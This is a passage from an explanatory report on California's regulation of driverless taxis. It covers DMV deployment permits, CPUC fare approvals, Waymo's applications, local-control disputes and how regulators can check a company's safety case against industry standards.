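Most of the other items are certifications. The company certifies that its vehicles meet federal safety standards, or supplies an exemption. It also certifies that they meet current industry standards for resisting cyberattacks, and that the automated driving system is designed to obey traffic law except where breaking a rule makes people safer. It promises to update the software and maps as roads and laws change. Each vehicle needs a recorder that saves sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years.

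A vehicle with no driver also needs a monitored communication link, with a backup network, so that passengers can reach remote staff. The company must explain what happens if the link fails and how the car would come to a controlled stop after a system failure. It must also supply photographs of the equipment remote staff use. Since 1 July 2026, it has also had to certify that trained staff will answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and can stop the vehicle or have it moved.

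Finally, there are administrative items:

- a $3,275 fee and a manufacturer's licence number
- proof of insurance, a bond or self-insurance
- confirmation that the company has registered with NHTSA
- a copy of the notice to local authorities, with a list of the roads and operating hours
- the plan for first responders
- a privacy disclosure for passengers
- an education plan for owners, if the company will sell or lease the vehicles

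The person who completes each plan or report signs it under penalty of perjury. Under section 228.08(a)(15), the company also certifies that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for public roads in California.

### How the DMV decides

The company must convince the DMV as well as provide its own certification. Under section 228.10(e), the DMV "shall approve" an application if the company has supplied everything required and has done the testing necessary "to satisfy the department" that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". "Exacerbating injury" covers a car that makes an existing injury worse, for example by driving on with an injured person underneath.

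The word "shall" means that once the testing has satisfied the DMV about the risk, it cannot refuse a complete application because taxi drivers would lose work or a city would prefer fewer cars. It has much more freedom in deciding whether the testing is satisfactory, since no crash rate guarantees approval or rules it out. It can also ask for any further information it considers necessary and consult outside experts about the safety case.

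For a driverless vehicle, the DMV must also give public notice and wait 30 days before approving the application. If it refuses, it must notify the company in writing. The company then has 60 days to request a hearing before the DMV's director or a DMV employee the director chooses.

### Should the DMV have this much discretion?

A company must explain which safety standards and methods it used. The California DMV decided not to prescribe a particular standard or method because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving systems and engineers have several recognised approaches.

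Discretion also lets the DMV judge services as different as a 25 mph shuttle and a freeway taxi, and a new company that has driven very few miles doesn't have to prove a crash rate. The DMV can still refuse a vehicle with a good overall record if, for example, it fails to stop for school buses.

The main argument against this discretion is that nobody outside the DMV can tell what standard it applies. A company cannot know in advance whether it will pass, and two companies with similar records could receive different answers. The DMV could also become stricter after a widely publicised crash, or more lenient under pressure from industry, without changing the rules. Section 228.10 does not require the DMV to publish reasons when it approves an application. Companies can also redact confidential business information from the public version of an application, although they must justify the redactions.

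A company does not have to submit all the evidence for its safety case, which the DMV said could be "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV changed its definition of a safety case after public comments, and the final version requires a description of how the evidence supports the case. This is a reasonable way to keep an application readable, but examiners who see only the company's account may not notice a weak test unless something prompts them to request the results.

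The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which explained the December 2025 draft, referred to a "completed" safety case. In another change, the department later removed the word "completed" because companies keep revising a safety case for as long as they use the system. This is realistic, since both the software and the roads change, but it also means that the DMV may approve a service based on an argument the company is still developing.

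The DMV's explanation is a better reason for letting companies choose their engineering methods than for leaving "unreasonable risk" undefined. A government can allow that choice and still specify the result companies must achieve, as the European Union does when it compares the overall risk with that of human driving in similar services. California could also keep its discretion but require each company to state its own acceptance criterion, and publish that criterion with the permit. This would not settle how safe a taxi should be, but other people could see what the DMV had accepted.

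### Changes that need a new approval

A deployment permit covers a particular service. Under section 228.12, a company must apply again before it does any of the following:

- changes the level of automation
- adds a type of road
- raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph above the speed on the permit
- enters a new geographic area
- removes a restriction, such as a ban on driving in heavy rain
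- adds a make or model of vehicle
- changes the days or hours of operation

The company pays another $3,275, submits an updated description of its safety case and drives at least 25,000 autonomous test miles, or 10,000 with a low-speed vehicle. It may test with or without a safety driver, so an existing driverless service could expand into a new city without first running driverless tests there.

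The 25,000-mile minimum is the same for every change on the list. A company that wants to start an hour earlier on Sundays needs as many test miles as one that wants to add freeways, although freeways introduce far more new hazards. The company must again drive the miles throughout the intended operational design domain, but the rules do not say how many must be in the new part. If a company adds one suburb to a large existing area, the DMV has to decide how many of the miles should be driven there.

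Some important changes are missing from the list. A company with a 50 mph limit on its permit could raise it to 65 mph on the same type of road without an amendment, even though the car would have 69% more kinetic energy. New driving software does not by itself require an amendment either, so a company could replace most of the software that the DMV assessed and keep the same permit. The DMV has good reason not to review every update, because companies release them often and some fix dangerous faults.

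### What the new rules replaced

A marked-up copy of the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* shows how the deployment requirements changed. The table also includes the change in what companies report during testing.

| | Earlier rules | Rules adopted in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What must satisfy the DMV | The vehicles are safe to operate on public roads | The system does not pose an unreasonable risk |
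| Minimum test miles | None | 50,000 at each stage for most light vehicles |
| Safety argument | A copy of any safety assessment the company had already published | A description of the safety case |
| Collisions | The cause of each significant collision and what the company did about it | Copies of the past year's reports to NHTSA |
| Takeovers by safety drivers | Disengagements | Takeovers in response to a system failure |

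The DMV must already have been accepting some risk under the old test, even though that test sounds stricter, and the new wording makes that explicit. The DMV approved Waymo's expansion in November 2025 under the old test.

The new rules require more information overall, but the old ones had the advantage of requiring a company to explain what it had done to address the cause of every collision that injured someone or did more than $1,000 of damage. The new list of operational data does not include that explanation, although the DMV can ask for it.

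#### Why the DMV dropped disengagement reports

A disengagement is a switch out of autonomous mode, usually because the safety driver takes over. According to the California DMV, companies had to report every disengagement during testing, including routine and precautionary ones. Commenters argued that this produced many reports with little bearing on safety. The department agreed that the counts did not provide meaningful insight into safety.

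Suppose one company tests on quiet suburban streets and reports a disengagement every 20,000 miles, while another tests downtown and reports one every 5,000. The second company may have better software and a harder route, or it may have told its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble. Ranking companies by these figures would reward the first company for choosing easier roads. It would also give companies a reason to discourage their drivers from intervening, which could make testing more dangerous.

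Companies now report a takeover only when the safety driver is responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. They send these reports every month and describe the cause in plain language. They must include every such takeover, even if a later simulation suggests the car would not have crashed.

This removes many irrelevant reports but makes the company's classification more important. Suppose the software works as designed but misjudges a cyclist's speed, and the driver takes over. The company might argue that nothing malfunctioned, although a safety regulator would want to know about the misjudgment. The definition includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and the DMV can demand sensor data about a reported failure, but it cannot easily question a takeover that the company never reports.

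### When the rules apply, and a lawsuit against them

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that some provisions applied immediately and others would follow in stages. Test companies must report system failures, immobilisations, hard braking and miles driven starting 120 days after the rules took effect, which is 26 August 2026, counting from 28 April. A company applying soon after that date would still need twelve months of braking and immobilisation records, so it would have to take the earlier months from its own logs.

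The same rules opened California's roads to heavy driverless trucks. Teamsters California, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the DMV over this in Alameda County Superior Court on 5 August 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Teamsters challenge California rules allowing driverless trucks* (2026). In *As Waymo Safety Concerns Mount, Lawsuit Contends DMV Decision Skirted the Law* (2026), the union accuses the DMV of avoiding a legally required study of the economic effects and of failing to consider the danger to other motorists.

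The union wants the judge to set aside the amended regulations and stop the DMV from enforcing them, Missoula Current reported. The union also wants the judge to declare them "major", which would require an impact assessment. The DMV had not responded in court when NBC Palm Springs (2026) covered the case on the day of filing. Within days, the DMV gave Aurora and Kodiak the state's first permits to test driverless truck technology, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

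The union's complaint is mainly about trucks, but the DMV adopted the truck and taxi provisions together. If the judge set aside all of them, the ruling would also remove the mileage minimums and the safety case requirement for taxis, and the earlier rules would presumably return. A narrower ruling could remove only the truck provisions.

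## What does California's utilities commission add before fares may be charged?

After getting a DMV deployment permit, a driverless taxi company must ask the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for permission to charge fares. The CPUC already licensed limousines and other hired cars, which state law calls charter-party carriers, and it puts driverless taxi companies in the same category. Its authority covers passenger safety, consumer protection and the fitness of the companies.

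The DMV judges the driving, so the CPUC concentrates on the passenger. A human taxi driver checks that the right person has got in, helps someone who cannot find the door, and decides what to do if a stranger bangs on the window. The CPUC requires a driverless taxi company to explain in writing how it will do these things without a driver.

### Four programmes

The CPUC created two pilot programmes in 2018, in decision D.18-05-043. Its *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (D.20-11-046, 2020) added two deployment programmes.

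| Programme | Driver's seat | DMV permit the company needs | Can it charge fares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Safety driver | Testing | No |
| Driverless pilot | Empty | Driverless testing | No |
| Drivered deployment | Safety driver | Deployment | Yes |
| Driverless deployment | Empty | Deployment | Yes |

A company that joins a pilot must attest that its cars have operated on California roads for 30 days since the DMV issued the testing permit. The CPUC wanted the fleet to gain local experience before carrying passengers. The ban on fares tends to keep a pilot small, because the company loses money on every trip.

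### The Passenger Safety Plan

To join the driverless deployment programme, a company must hold the DMV permit, insure its cars and submit a Passenger Safety Plan. The plan describes how the company will:

- minimise the risks to passengers in a car with no driver
- prevent and respond to assault and harassment between strangers, if it offers shared rides
- respond to danger inside or outside the car, such as a hostile person
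- teach passengers about the technology and the safety procedures
- help passengers identify the right car and get in and out safely
- let passengers contact staff during the ride, and give them a timely and complete response
- collect, answer and keep comments and complaints
- make these measures work for all passengers, including those with limited mobility or impaired vision

None of these requirements includes a number. The DMV requires staff to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, but the CPUC does not define a "timely" response to a passenger. The CPUC's 2025 draft *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules* asked whether the commission should set response times and minimum staffing for remote support.

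A complete plan can still work badly if, for example, it describes an excellent help button but doesn't provide enough staff to answer it when hundreds of cars stop at once. The *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives the CPUC a better chance of noticing such problems. Companies must now report incidents trip by trip, including traffic citations and stoppages without a collision, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*. They must also report any collision to the CPUC and NHTSA within one day.

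### When the commissioners vote and when staff decide

A company asks for permission by filing an advice letter. For a first driverless deployment permit, this must be a "Tier 3" letter. CPUC staff review the letter and draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote on it in public. Starting to offer shared rides also requires a Tier 3 letter.

Staff can approve most later changes through a "Tier 2" letter. They decide only whether the request falls within what the commissioners have already authorised. The public has 20 days to protest, for example on the grounds that the application contains a material error or would break the law, but cannot reopen a policy the commissioners have settled.

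A company must file a Tier 2 letter before making any change that would "materially affect" its Passenger Safety Plan. The 2020 decision does not define that phrase, but when the commissioners approved the first driverless deployment permit, for Cruise, they said the phrase covers changes to the hours, area, road types, speeds or weather in which the cars may operate.

Staff have since found that expanding the service area may barely change the plan. Waymo's 2024 plan, which added parts of Los Angeles, differed little from its original, which makes sense because passengers there need much the same help as those in San Francisco. The CPUC therefore asked in 2025 whether it should keep requiring a review for every such change. Dropping the review would save work, but the public would lose a chance to learn about an expansion and object to it.

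### Waymo's four applications

Waymo has been through this process four times, as the California Public Utilities Commission recorded in its August 2026 approval.

| Area | DMV approval | Application to the CPUC | CPUC approval | Days from application to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before the application | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023, by the commissioners | 241 |
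| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024, by staff | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, and San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025, by staff | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and the Ojai vehicle | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026, by staff | 198 |

Several opponents of the Los Angeles expansion asked the commissioners to review the staff's approval. The commissioners upheld it on 20 June 2024.

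#### The 2023 vote and the court case

On 10 August 2023 the commissioners voted on applications from Waymo and Cruise. The vote would determine whether the companies could charge for rides at any hour and expand their fleets, according to KALW's *California regulators to decide fate of San Francisco robo taxis* (2023). Olga Miranda, a leader of the Service Employees International Union, supported Waymo and Cruise because her members cleaned the companies' buildings and expected more work. A Lyft driver feared losing his livelihood.

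San Francisco's transport agency had urged the state to collect more data first. It told the CPUC that the cars stopped where they were instead of pulling over when they could not determine how to proceed, and that they had trouble with construction sites and officers directing traffic. KALW (2023) also reported that the DMV had received 627 collision reports by 25 July. That total is weak evidence for either side without the number of miles driven or the severity of the crashes.

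The commissioners approved both applications. The city's agency, SFMTA, challenged Waymo's permit, arguing that the commissioners had checked only whether the company met the minimum requirements of the 2020 decision. They had not asked whether those requirements were still adequate, even though they had evidence that driverless cars had got in the way of emergency crews more than 50 times, in some cases by driving over fire hoses. The agency also complained that the permit did not require Waymo to avoid such incidents or even report them.

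San Francisco went to court, and in 2025 the California Court of Appeal left Waymo's permit in place (*City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*). In such a case the court decides whether an agency acted lawfully, so the ruling does not show that the cars drove well or that the requirements were adequate. Cruise had already withdrawn from California after the DMV suspended its permit in October 2023.

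The commission's reporting rules of November 2024 addressed part of the city's complaint by giving regulators a record of stoppages, but they set no limit on how many a company may have.

#### The 2026 approval

Waymo's fourth application took more than three times as long as either of the expansions before it. CPUC staff asked for more information about some parents sending children alone in driverless taxis, which the CPUC forbids, and about what happens to riders when the service fails, a question raised by the San Francisco power outage of December 2025.

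Waymo described its age checks for new accounts, its methods for detecting and dealing with a child in the car, and its penalties for customers who break the rules. Its account holders in California must be at least 18. It also described the incident teams, operational changes and rider messages it uses to handle disruptions. The staff found that this answered their questions, but their decision gives no figures for how many children ride alone or how often Waymo detects them, so it does not show how well the precautions work.

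The staff rejected protests from two San Diego objectors about blocked trolleys, lost taxi business and local control as attempts to reopen the 2020 decision. As Waymo had pointed out, neither objector had claimed that the application was incomplete or the safety plan inadequate.

The staff were probably right about their own powers, but leaving road safety to the DMV creates a gap. The DMV's test concerns accidents, death and injury, so a taxi that delays a thousand trolley passengers without endangering anyone might pass. The CPUC's review of the Passenger Safety Plan concerns the people inside the taxi. The transit operator would therefore have to rely on a change in the rules.

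The approval allows service in Sacramento, the rest of the Bay Area, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo planned to expand gradually, starting with San Diego.

### Should cities have a say?

Cities and unions want local governments to have more control over driverless taxis. Cities run the buses and fire engines that a stopped car can block, and they know which streets matter most in an emergency. After the December 2025 outage, SEIU 1021 complained in *Uber and Lyft drivers join freight delivery* that local governments had no procedure for ordering driverless cars off the road, and that Waymo treated its data on emergencies as confidential.

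Competition is another reason. San Diego's taxicab committee pointed out that taxis face more local regulation than app-based ride services such as Uber and Lyft, and feared that driverless services would widen the gap. The complaint about fairness is reasonable, but a local veto calls for caution because a city could use it to protect taxi companies from a safer competitor. San Diego's transit operator regulates the local taxi trade and objected to Waymo partly on that trade's behalf.

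The CPUC declined to give cities a veto in its 2020 decision. Waymo mainly argues that local vetoes would make the rules differ from city to city. A trip from San Francisco to San José can pass through more than a dozen cities, and a refusal by one of them could force a long detour or end the service. Many groups also want the taxis to serve more places, including organisations of blind people, which supported Waymo's 2026 application. A local ban would deny their members a way to travel alone.

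The patchwork argument is a strong reason to deny cities a veto, but a weaker one to deny them smaller powers. A city could order cars away from a fire, or choose where they stop for passengers, without deciding whether the service may operate.

In September 2026 California's governor signed a law of this kind, Senate Bill 1246, which takes effect in July 2028. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* lists its main requirements. Companies must let emergency officials move or shut down a vehicle remotely, send a local technician when officials ask, and tell cities and counties when an outage affects the companies' cars. They must also report response times to the state every quarter. If a car blocks an emergency vehicle for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician, the fine can reach $10,000. Cities and counties can take legal action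 against companies that break the law but still cannot refuse a service.

The campaign continued after the new law. Ride-hail drivers, public employees and local officials rallied outside a CPUC meeting on 29 October (KQED, *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*). In November the DMV banned Waymo from state freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). After that ban and an incident at a trolley station, San Diego transport officials called for more local control (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

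### What Zoox and Tesla may do

Zoox, which Amazon owns, is in the CPUC's driverless pilot. It can carry the public without a driver, but it cannot charge fares. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so it needed exemptions from rules written for ordinary cars. The CPUC's 19-point inspection, for example, covers windscreen wipers, mirrors and the speedometer. To charge fares, Zoox would need a DMV deployment permit and then a vote of the commissioners.

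Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area began in 2025 under an ordinary charter-party permit, with a human driver using the company's driver-assistance software. California does not count this level 2 automation as autonomous, so such a service can charge fares without an autonomous vehicle permit from either agency or a Passenger Safety Plan. When the CPUC drafted its 2025 order, it had no specific rules for driver assistance in hired cars, and it asked whether it should require driver training or passengers' consent.

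The same order listed three companies with DMV deployment permits: Waymo, Nuro (which delivers goods) and Mercedes-Benz (which sells a level 3 system). Tesla was not among them. A Tesla taxi with an empty driver's seat would need the same two approvals as a Waymo. Tesla has also proposed letting owners rent out their cars as driverless taxis. The CPUC's programmes are designed for a single company that makes, owns and runs the fleet, so Tesla's proposal would probably require new rules about who maintains the cars and who answers to the regulator.

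### The proposed rules of September 2026

The CPUC is considering these questions in proceeding R.25-08-013, which it opened in August 2025. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed on 4 September, would settle some of the administrative questions. It has no legal force unless the commissioners adopt it, and the earliest they could vote was 8 October. KQED reported on 30 October that the commission was still adopting new rules. It is unclear whether the commissioners have since voted or changed the text.

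#### Published operating limits

Under the proposal, companies in the driverless pilot and drivered deployment programmes would have to disclose the main limits of their operational design domains by submitting a map, a list of cities and counties, and the permitted hours, road types, weather and speeds. They would have to send an update within one business day after the DMV approved a change. Companies in the driverless deployment programme already disclose their limits through their advice letters.

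Tesla argued that operating limits contain trade secrets, and other companies said the DMV's information was enough. The proposal keeps the underlying technical data confidential but treats the basic limits as public. This seems reasonable, since riders and other road users will see where and when the cars drive. The DMV already publishes most of the same information for driverless testing and deployment, so the proposal would add the most public information about services with a safety driver.

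Los Angeles's transport department wanted companies to provide a new 30-day attestation before making certain changes, such as adding freeways. The proposal does not require one, because an existing operator already has experience on the road. That reasoning is weak for freeways, since experience on city streets is poor evidence of how well a vehicle will drive on them. Still, the DMV requires 25,000 test miles for such a change, and a signed statement about 30 days of driving might add little useful information.

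#### Airports

Companies in the deployment programmes can already serve an airport with its permission. The proposal would extend this to companies in the driverless pilot. For its first airport, a driverless company would submit the airport's written permission, proof that the DMV's approval covers the area, and a Passenger Safety Plan that addresses the airport's risks. For later airports, it could attest that its existing plan covers them. Companies that already serve an airport could continue, but would have 30 days to update their plans.

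San Francisco's taxi workers wanted a moratorium on commercial airport service, but the proposal leaves the choice to each airport. Airports would therefore keep the power to refuse the service, which cities don't have over their own streets, even if they own the airport.

#### Reinstatement after a suspension

If the DMV suspends or revokes a company's permit, the company automatically loses its CPUC authorisation too. The current rules are unclear about how it gets that authorisation back. The 2018 decision requires the commission to determine that a pilot service is safe to resume, while the 2020 decision requires a deployment service only to wait for the DMV.

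Under the proposal, the company would have to fix the problem behind the suspension and show CPUC staff that it had done so and that the DMV had restored its permit. The staff could then restore the authorisation without a vote. If the fix materially changed its Passenger Safety Plan, the company would also need approval for a new plan. The staff could refer unusual or disputed cases to the commissioners.

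Several city agencies wanted the commissioners to decide, and SEIU wanted approval from local agencies as well. Zoox suggested that staff handle isolated incidents and the commissioners handle systemic risks to passengers. This has the advantage of guaranteeing a public vote in the most serious cases, whereas the proposal lets staff decide when to refer a case to the commissioners. The proposal is also inconsistent, because its order applies to all autonomous services but the legal conclusion behind it mentions only the pilots and drivered deployment.

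#### Children riding alone

The proposed decision postpones the rules on unaccompanied minors, so the ban on carrying them remains in force for now. The CPUC has asked whether it could adapt the rules it adopted in 2024 for ride-hail companies that carry children. Those rules cover background checks, driver training, safe pick-up and drop-off, and live tracking by parents.

Some of these would transfer easily to a driverless taxi. A parent can follow a trip on a phone whether or not the car has a driver. Background checks and training would have to apply to the remote staff who speak to the child. A driverless taxi removes the risk of leaving a child alone with an unknown driver, but no adult would be in the car if it stopped on a busy road at night. A rule allowing such trips would need to set a time limit for someone to reach the child.

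## What is a safety case, and how can a regulator check one?

Since April 2026, a company that wants to run driverless taxis in California has had to describe its safety case to the DMV. Other industries used safety cases first, often after a disaster. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) cites the inquiry into the 1988 fire that killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. Developers now also write safety cases for AI models, the subject of *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026).

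A safety case has four parts. The claim is a statement about the system, such as "the car stops for red lights". The evidence is test results, analyses and records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The assumptions are statements the company has not proved but which must be true for the argument to hold, such as "the city will report new traffic lights".

### Building a case for one claim

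Suppose a company claims that its car yields to pedestrians at unmarked crossings within its operational design domain. In California, an unmarked crossing is the unpainted part of an intersection where the sidewalk would continue across the road, and drivers must yield to pedestrians there. The figures in this example are invented.

The company first has to make the claim testable. It could define "yields" as slowing early enough that the pedestrian never has to hurry or step back. It could limit the operational design domain to streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, by day and night, in dry weather or light rain. Its acceptance criterion could be that the car yields in at least 999 of every 1,000 encounters.

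Engineers then carry out a hazard analysis, asking how the car could fail to yield. It might not detect the pedestrian in time because of a parked van or dark clothing. It might detect her but wrongly predict that she will wait. The brakes might fail, or the map might lack the crossing. A remote assistant might tell a waiting car to proceed just as someone steps off the kerb.

This analysis also produces requirements. A car that brakes gently, slowing by 3 metres per second every second after a half-second delay, needs about 49 metres to stop from 35 mph. The sensors must therefore detect a pedestrian about 50 metres away, and the car must approach more slowly where something blocks the view.

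The company can then divide the main claim into smaller ones and find evidence for each.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect a pedestrian 50 metres away | Closed-course tests with dummies of several sizes, by day, at night and in rain | The sensors respond to dummies as they do to people |
| The software expects the pedestrian to cross, and slows down | 10,000 simulated encounters with different speeds, angles and parked cars | Simulated pedestrians move like real ones |
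| The car still stops if a part fails | Tests in which engineers disable the main brakes or a sensor | The main and backup brakes do not fail together |
| The car behaves the same way on real streets | Encounters recorded during road tests | The test routes resemble the rest of the service area |
| Staff do not undermine the system | Drills for remote assistants, and records of sensor cleaning and map updates | Staff follow the procedures on a busy night |

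A single gap in the evidence could defeat a safety case's main claim. For example, some simulations give the driving software the exact position of every pedestrian, so they don't test whether the car would fail to detect someone. Unless the company also shows that its real sensors provide equally good information, 10,000 successful simulations show only that the car yields to people it has already detected.

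An examiner who sees only the overall success rate can also miss a situation in which the car fails much more often. Suppose the car yields in 9,995 of the 10,000 simulated encounters, which easily meets the criterion, but all five failures involve a pedestrian who emerges from behind a parked van at night. If the simulation included only 50 such encounters, the car failed in a tenth of them.

### What the standards cover

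Five standards cover different parts of this work. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses UL 4600 as the framework for the overall safety case and ISO standards for more specific tasks.

| Standard | Current edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Harm when nothing has broken |
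| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The safety case as a whole |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Machine learning in vehicles |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Design, testing and monitoring of level 3 and level 4 systems |

ISO's *Road vehicles. Functional safety* (2018), or ISO 26262, would apply to a brake controller that fails as the car nears the crossing. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the people involved could still prevent the harm. A worse rating requires more rigorous development. The last factor is hard to apply to a driverless taxi because nobody is at the wheel to recover from the fault. In 2023, according to Favarò and colleagues, engineers were still discussing how to count the vehicle's own ability to recover. Part of a new edition, also titled *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, reached the voting stage on 14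 October 2026.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers cases such as a car failing to yield even though every part works. It also addresses dangerous situations that the engineers have not yet thought of, which they try to find through analysis and testing.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. A company using it must consider anything that affects safety, including maintenance and roadside infrastructure, but most of cybersecurity is left to other documents. The standard lists topics to consider, and the company can choose its engineering methods. UL describes the requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

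The two newest standards are already due for revision. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, deals with errors in the output of a trained model, such as mistaking a crouching child for a bag. It covers machine learning in general but not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, which driverless taxis depend on. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers the complete automated driving system, from design to monitoring after release. It exempts systems already in use or under development when it came out in April 2025, including those of the established companies.

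A company that follows all five still has to choose figures such as the 999 in 1,000 for itself.

### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo has published more about its decisions than most companies. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) explains that the company assesses the hardware, the driving behaviour and the running of the fleet. It tests the driving in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. When a safety driver takes over, engineers simulate what the car would have done otherwise, so a takeover that prevented a crash still counts as evidence against the software. In a new place, staff first drive the cars manually. The software then drives with a safety driver on board, and Waymo leaves the driver's seat empty only after a separate decision.

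In the 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues describe a way to check whether the company's tests leave gaps. They classify each test of driving behaviour by five features:

- how severe the possible harm is
- whether the automated car starts the conflict or responds to someone else's mistake
- whether the test concerns traffic rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun
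- whether the system is working normally or has a fault
- whether the result describes single events or an overall rate

Waymo's comparison with the model driver NIEON, for example, covers only conflicts that other road users start, and only when the automated driving system is working normally. A car could do very well in this comparison and still cut in front of cyclists. The classification makes it easy to see that Waymo needs other tests for conflicts its own car starts.

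Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo uses before a release:

1. System safety: hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse
2. Cybersecurity: how feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do
3. Verification and validation: whether the system has passed the tests attached to each requirement
4. Collision avoidance: performance against a model driver in conflicts that others start
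5. Predicted collision risk: crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers
6. Impeded progress: improper stops, slowing and stranded cars
7. Traffic rules: how often the car breaks the most important ones
8. Vulnerable road users: behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists
9. High severity: performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often engineers discover new ones
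10. Conservative severity estimates: software bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause
11. Risk management: risks that remain above "very low" after the company has tried to reduce them
12. Field safety: monitoring after release, with the option of suspending the service

The expert responsible for each method proposes a target before the evaluation begins and reports the result. A committee of senior managers reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also limit a release by capping the fleet's mileage, introducing the software to a few cars at a time or excluding a condition such as dense fog.

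No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues argue that engineers cannot yet reduce such different risks to a single number. They say that one failed criterion seldom settles the decision, although a single event has blocked a release. Managers can therefore take account of a danger that the measurements miss, but they can also excuse a weak result because the others are strong, and an outsider could not easily tell whether they had good reasons.

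The paper, written by Waymo staff, leaves out the numerical targets. It calls for industry and regulators to agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum figures. That order makes sense for a national standard, but it doesn't explain why a regulator shouldn't see the current targets. Waymo sets them in advance, so the DMV could ask for a dated copy and check whether Waymo loosened any of them after the results came in.

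According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies the same analysis to software updates that affect safety. This goes further than California's rules, under which such an update does not by itself require a new DMV approval.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, published the structure of its safety case in 2021. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora supports this with narrower claims that the vehicles drive proficiently, respond safely to faults, keep improving, withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy company. It presents these in a diagram that branches from each claim into smaller ones, while Waymo uses tables. The public version omits most of the evidence, so a reader can see what Aurora intends to prove but not how well it has done so.

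### What independent auditors examined

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. Waymo (2025) reports that the auditors reviewed written policies and interviewed employees to assess the safety case programme. They concluded that it followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for arguments of this kind. In the remote assistance audit, they also spent several days watching staff at work.

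This kind of audit can reveal that a company ignores its own procedures, for example by approving releases before the reports are complete. Waymo's announcement mentions no test of how the cars drive and no independent recalculation of the results. A company could pass with carefully written arguments and orderly records, even if one argument relied on a poor simulation.

An earlier TÜV SÜD review, of Waymo's work with police and fire crews, included closed-course tests. Auditors took part in testing whether the car could recognise an officer's instructions and handle an active accident scene, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). These tests are stronger evidence than a policy review, though they cover only a small part of the driving a taxi does.

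### Nimrod, and the search for agreement

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had written and the Ministry of Defence had accepted, with QinetiQ acting as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. Fuel could escape and reach a very hot air pipe, but the people who wrote the safety case had rated a fire there as improbable. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the safety case into paperwork to confirm that belief. He also found that QinetiQ had failed to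 check the work properly.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that people writing a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe, when they should look for ways it could cause harm. She has also criticised branching diagrams because they encourage readers to treat each claim separately, even though many accidents come from interactions between parts that work well on their own.

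Favarò and colleagues accept that Leveson's criticism could apply to Waymo, so their tables list the limitations of each argument and the alternatives the company rejected, with reasons. The safety experts who write the case did not develop the tests it describes, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. These safeguards help, but everyone involved works for Waymo. The Nimrod safety case had an outside adviser and still failed, so independence matters less than whether the reviewer has the time and data to find an error.

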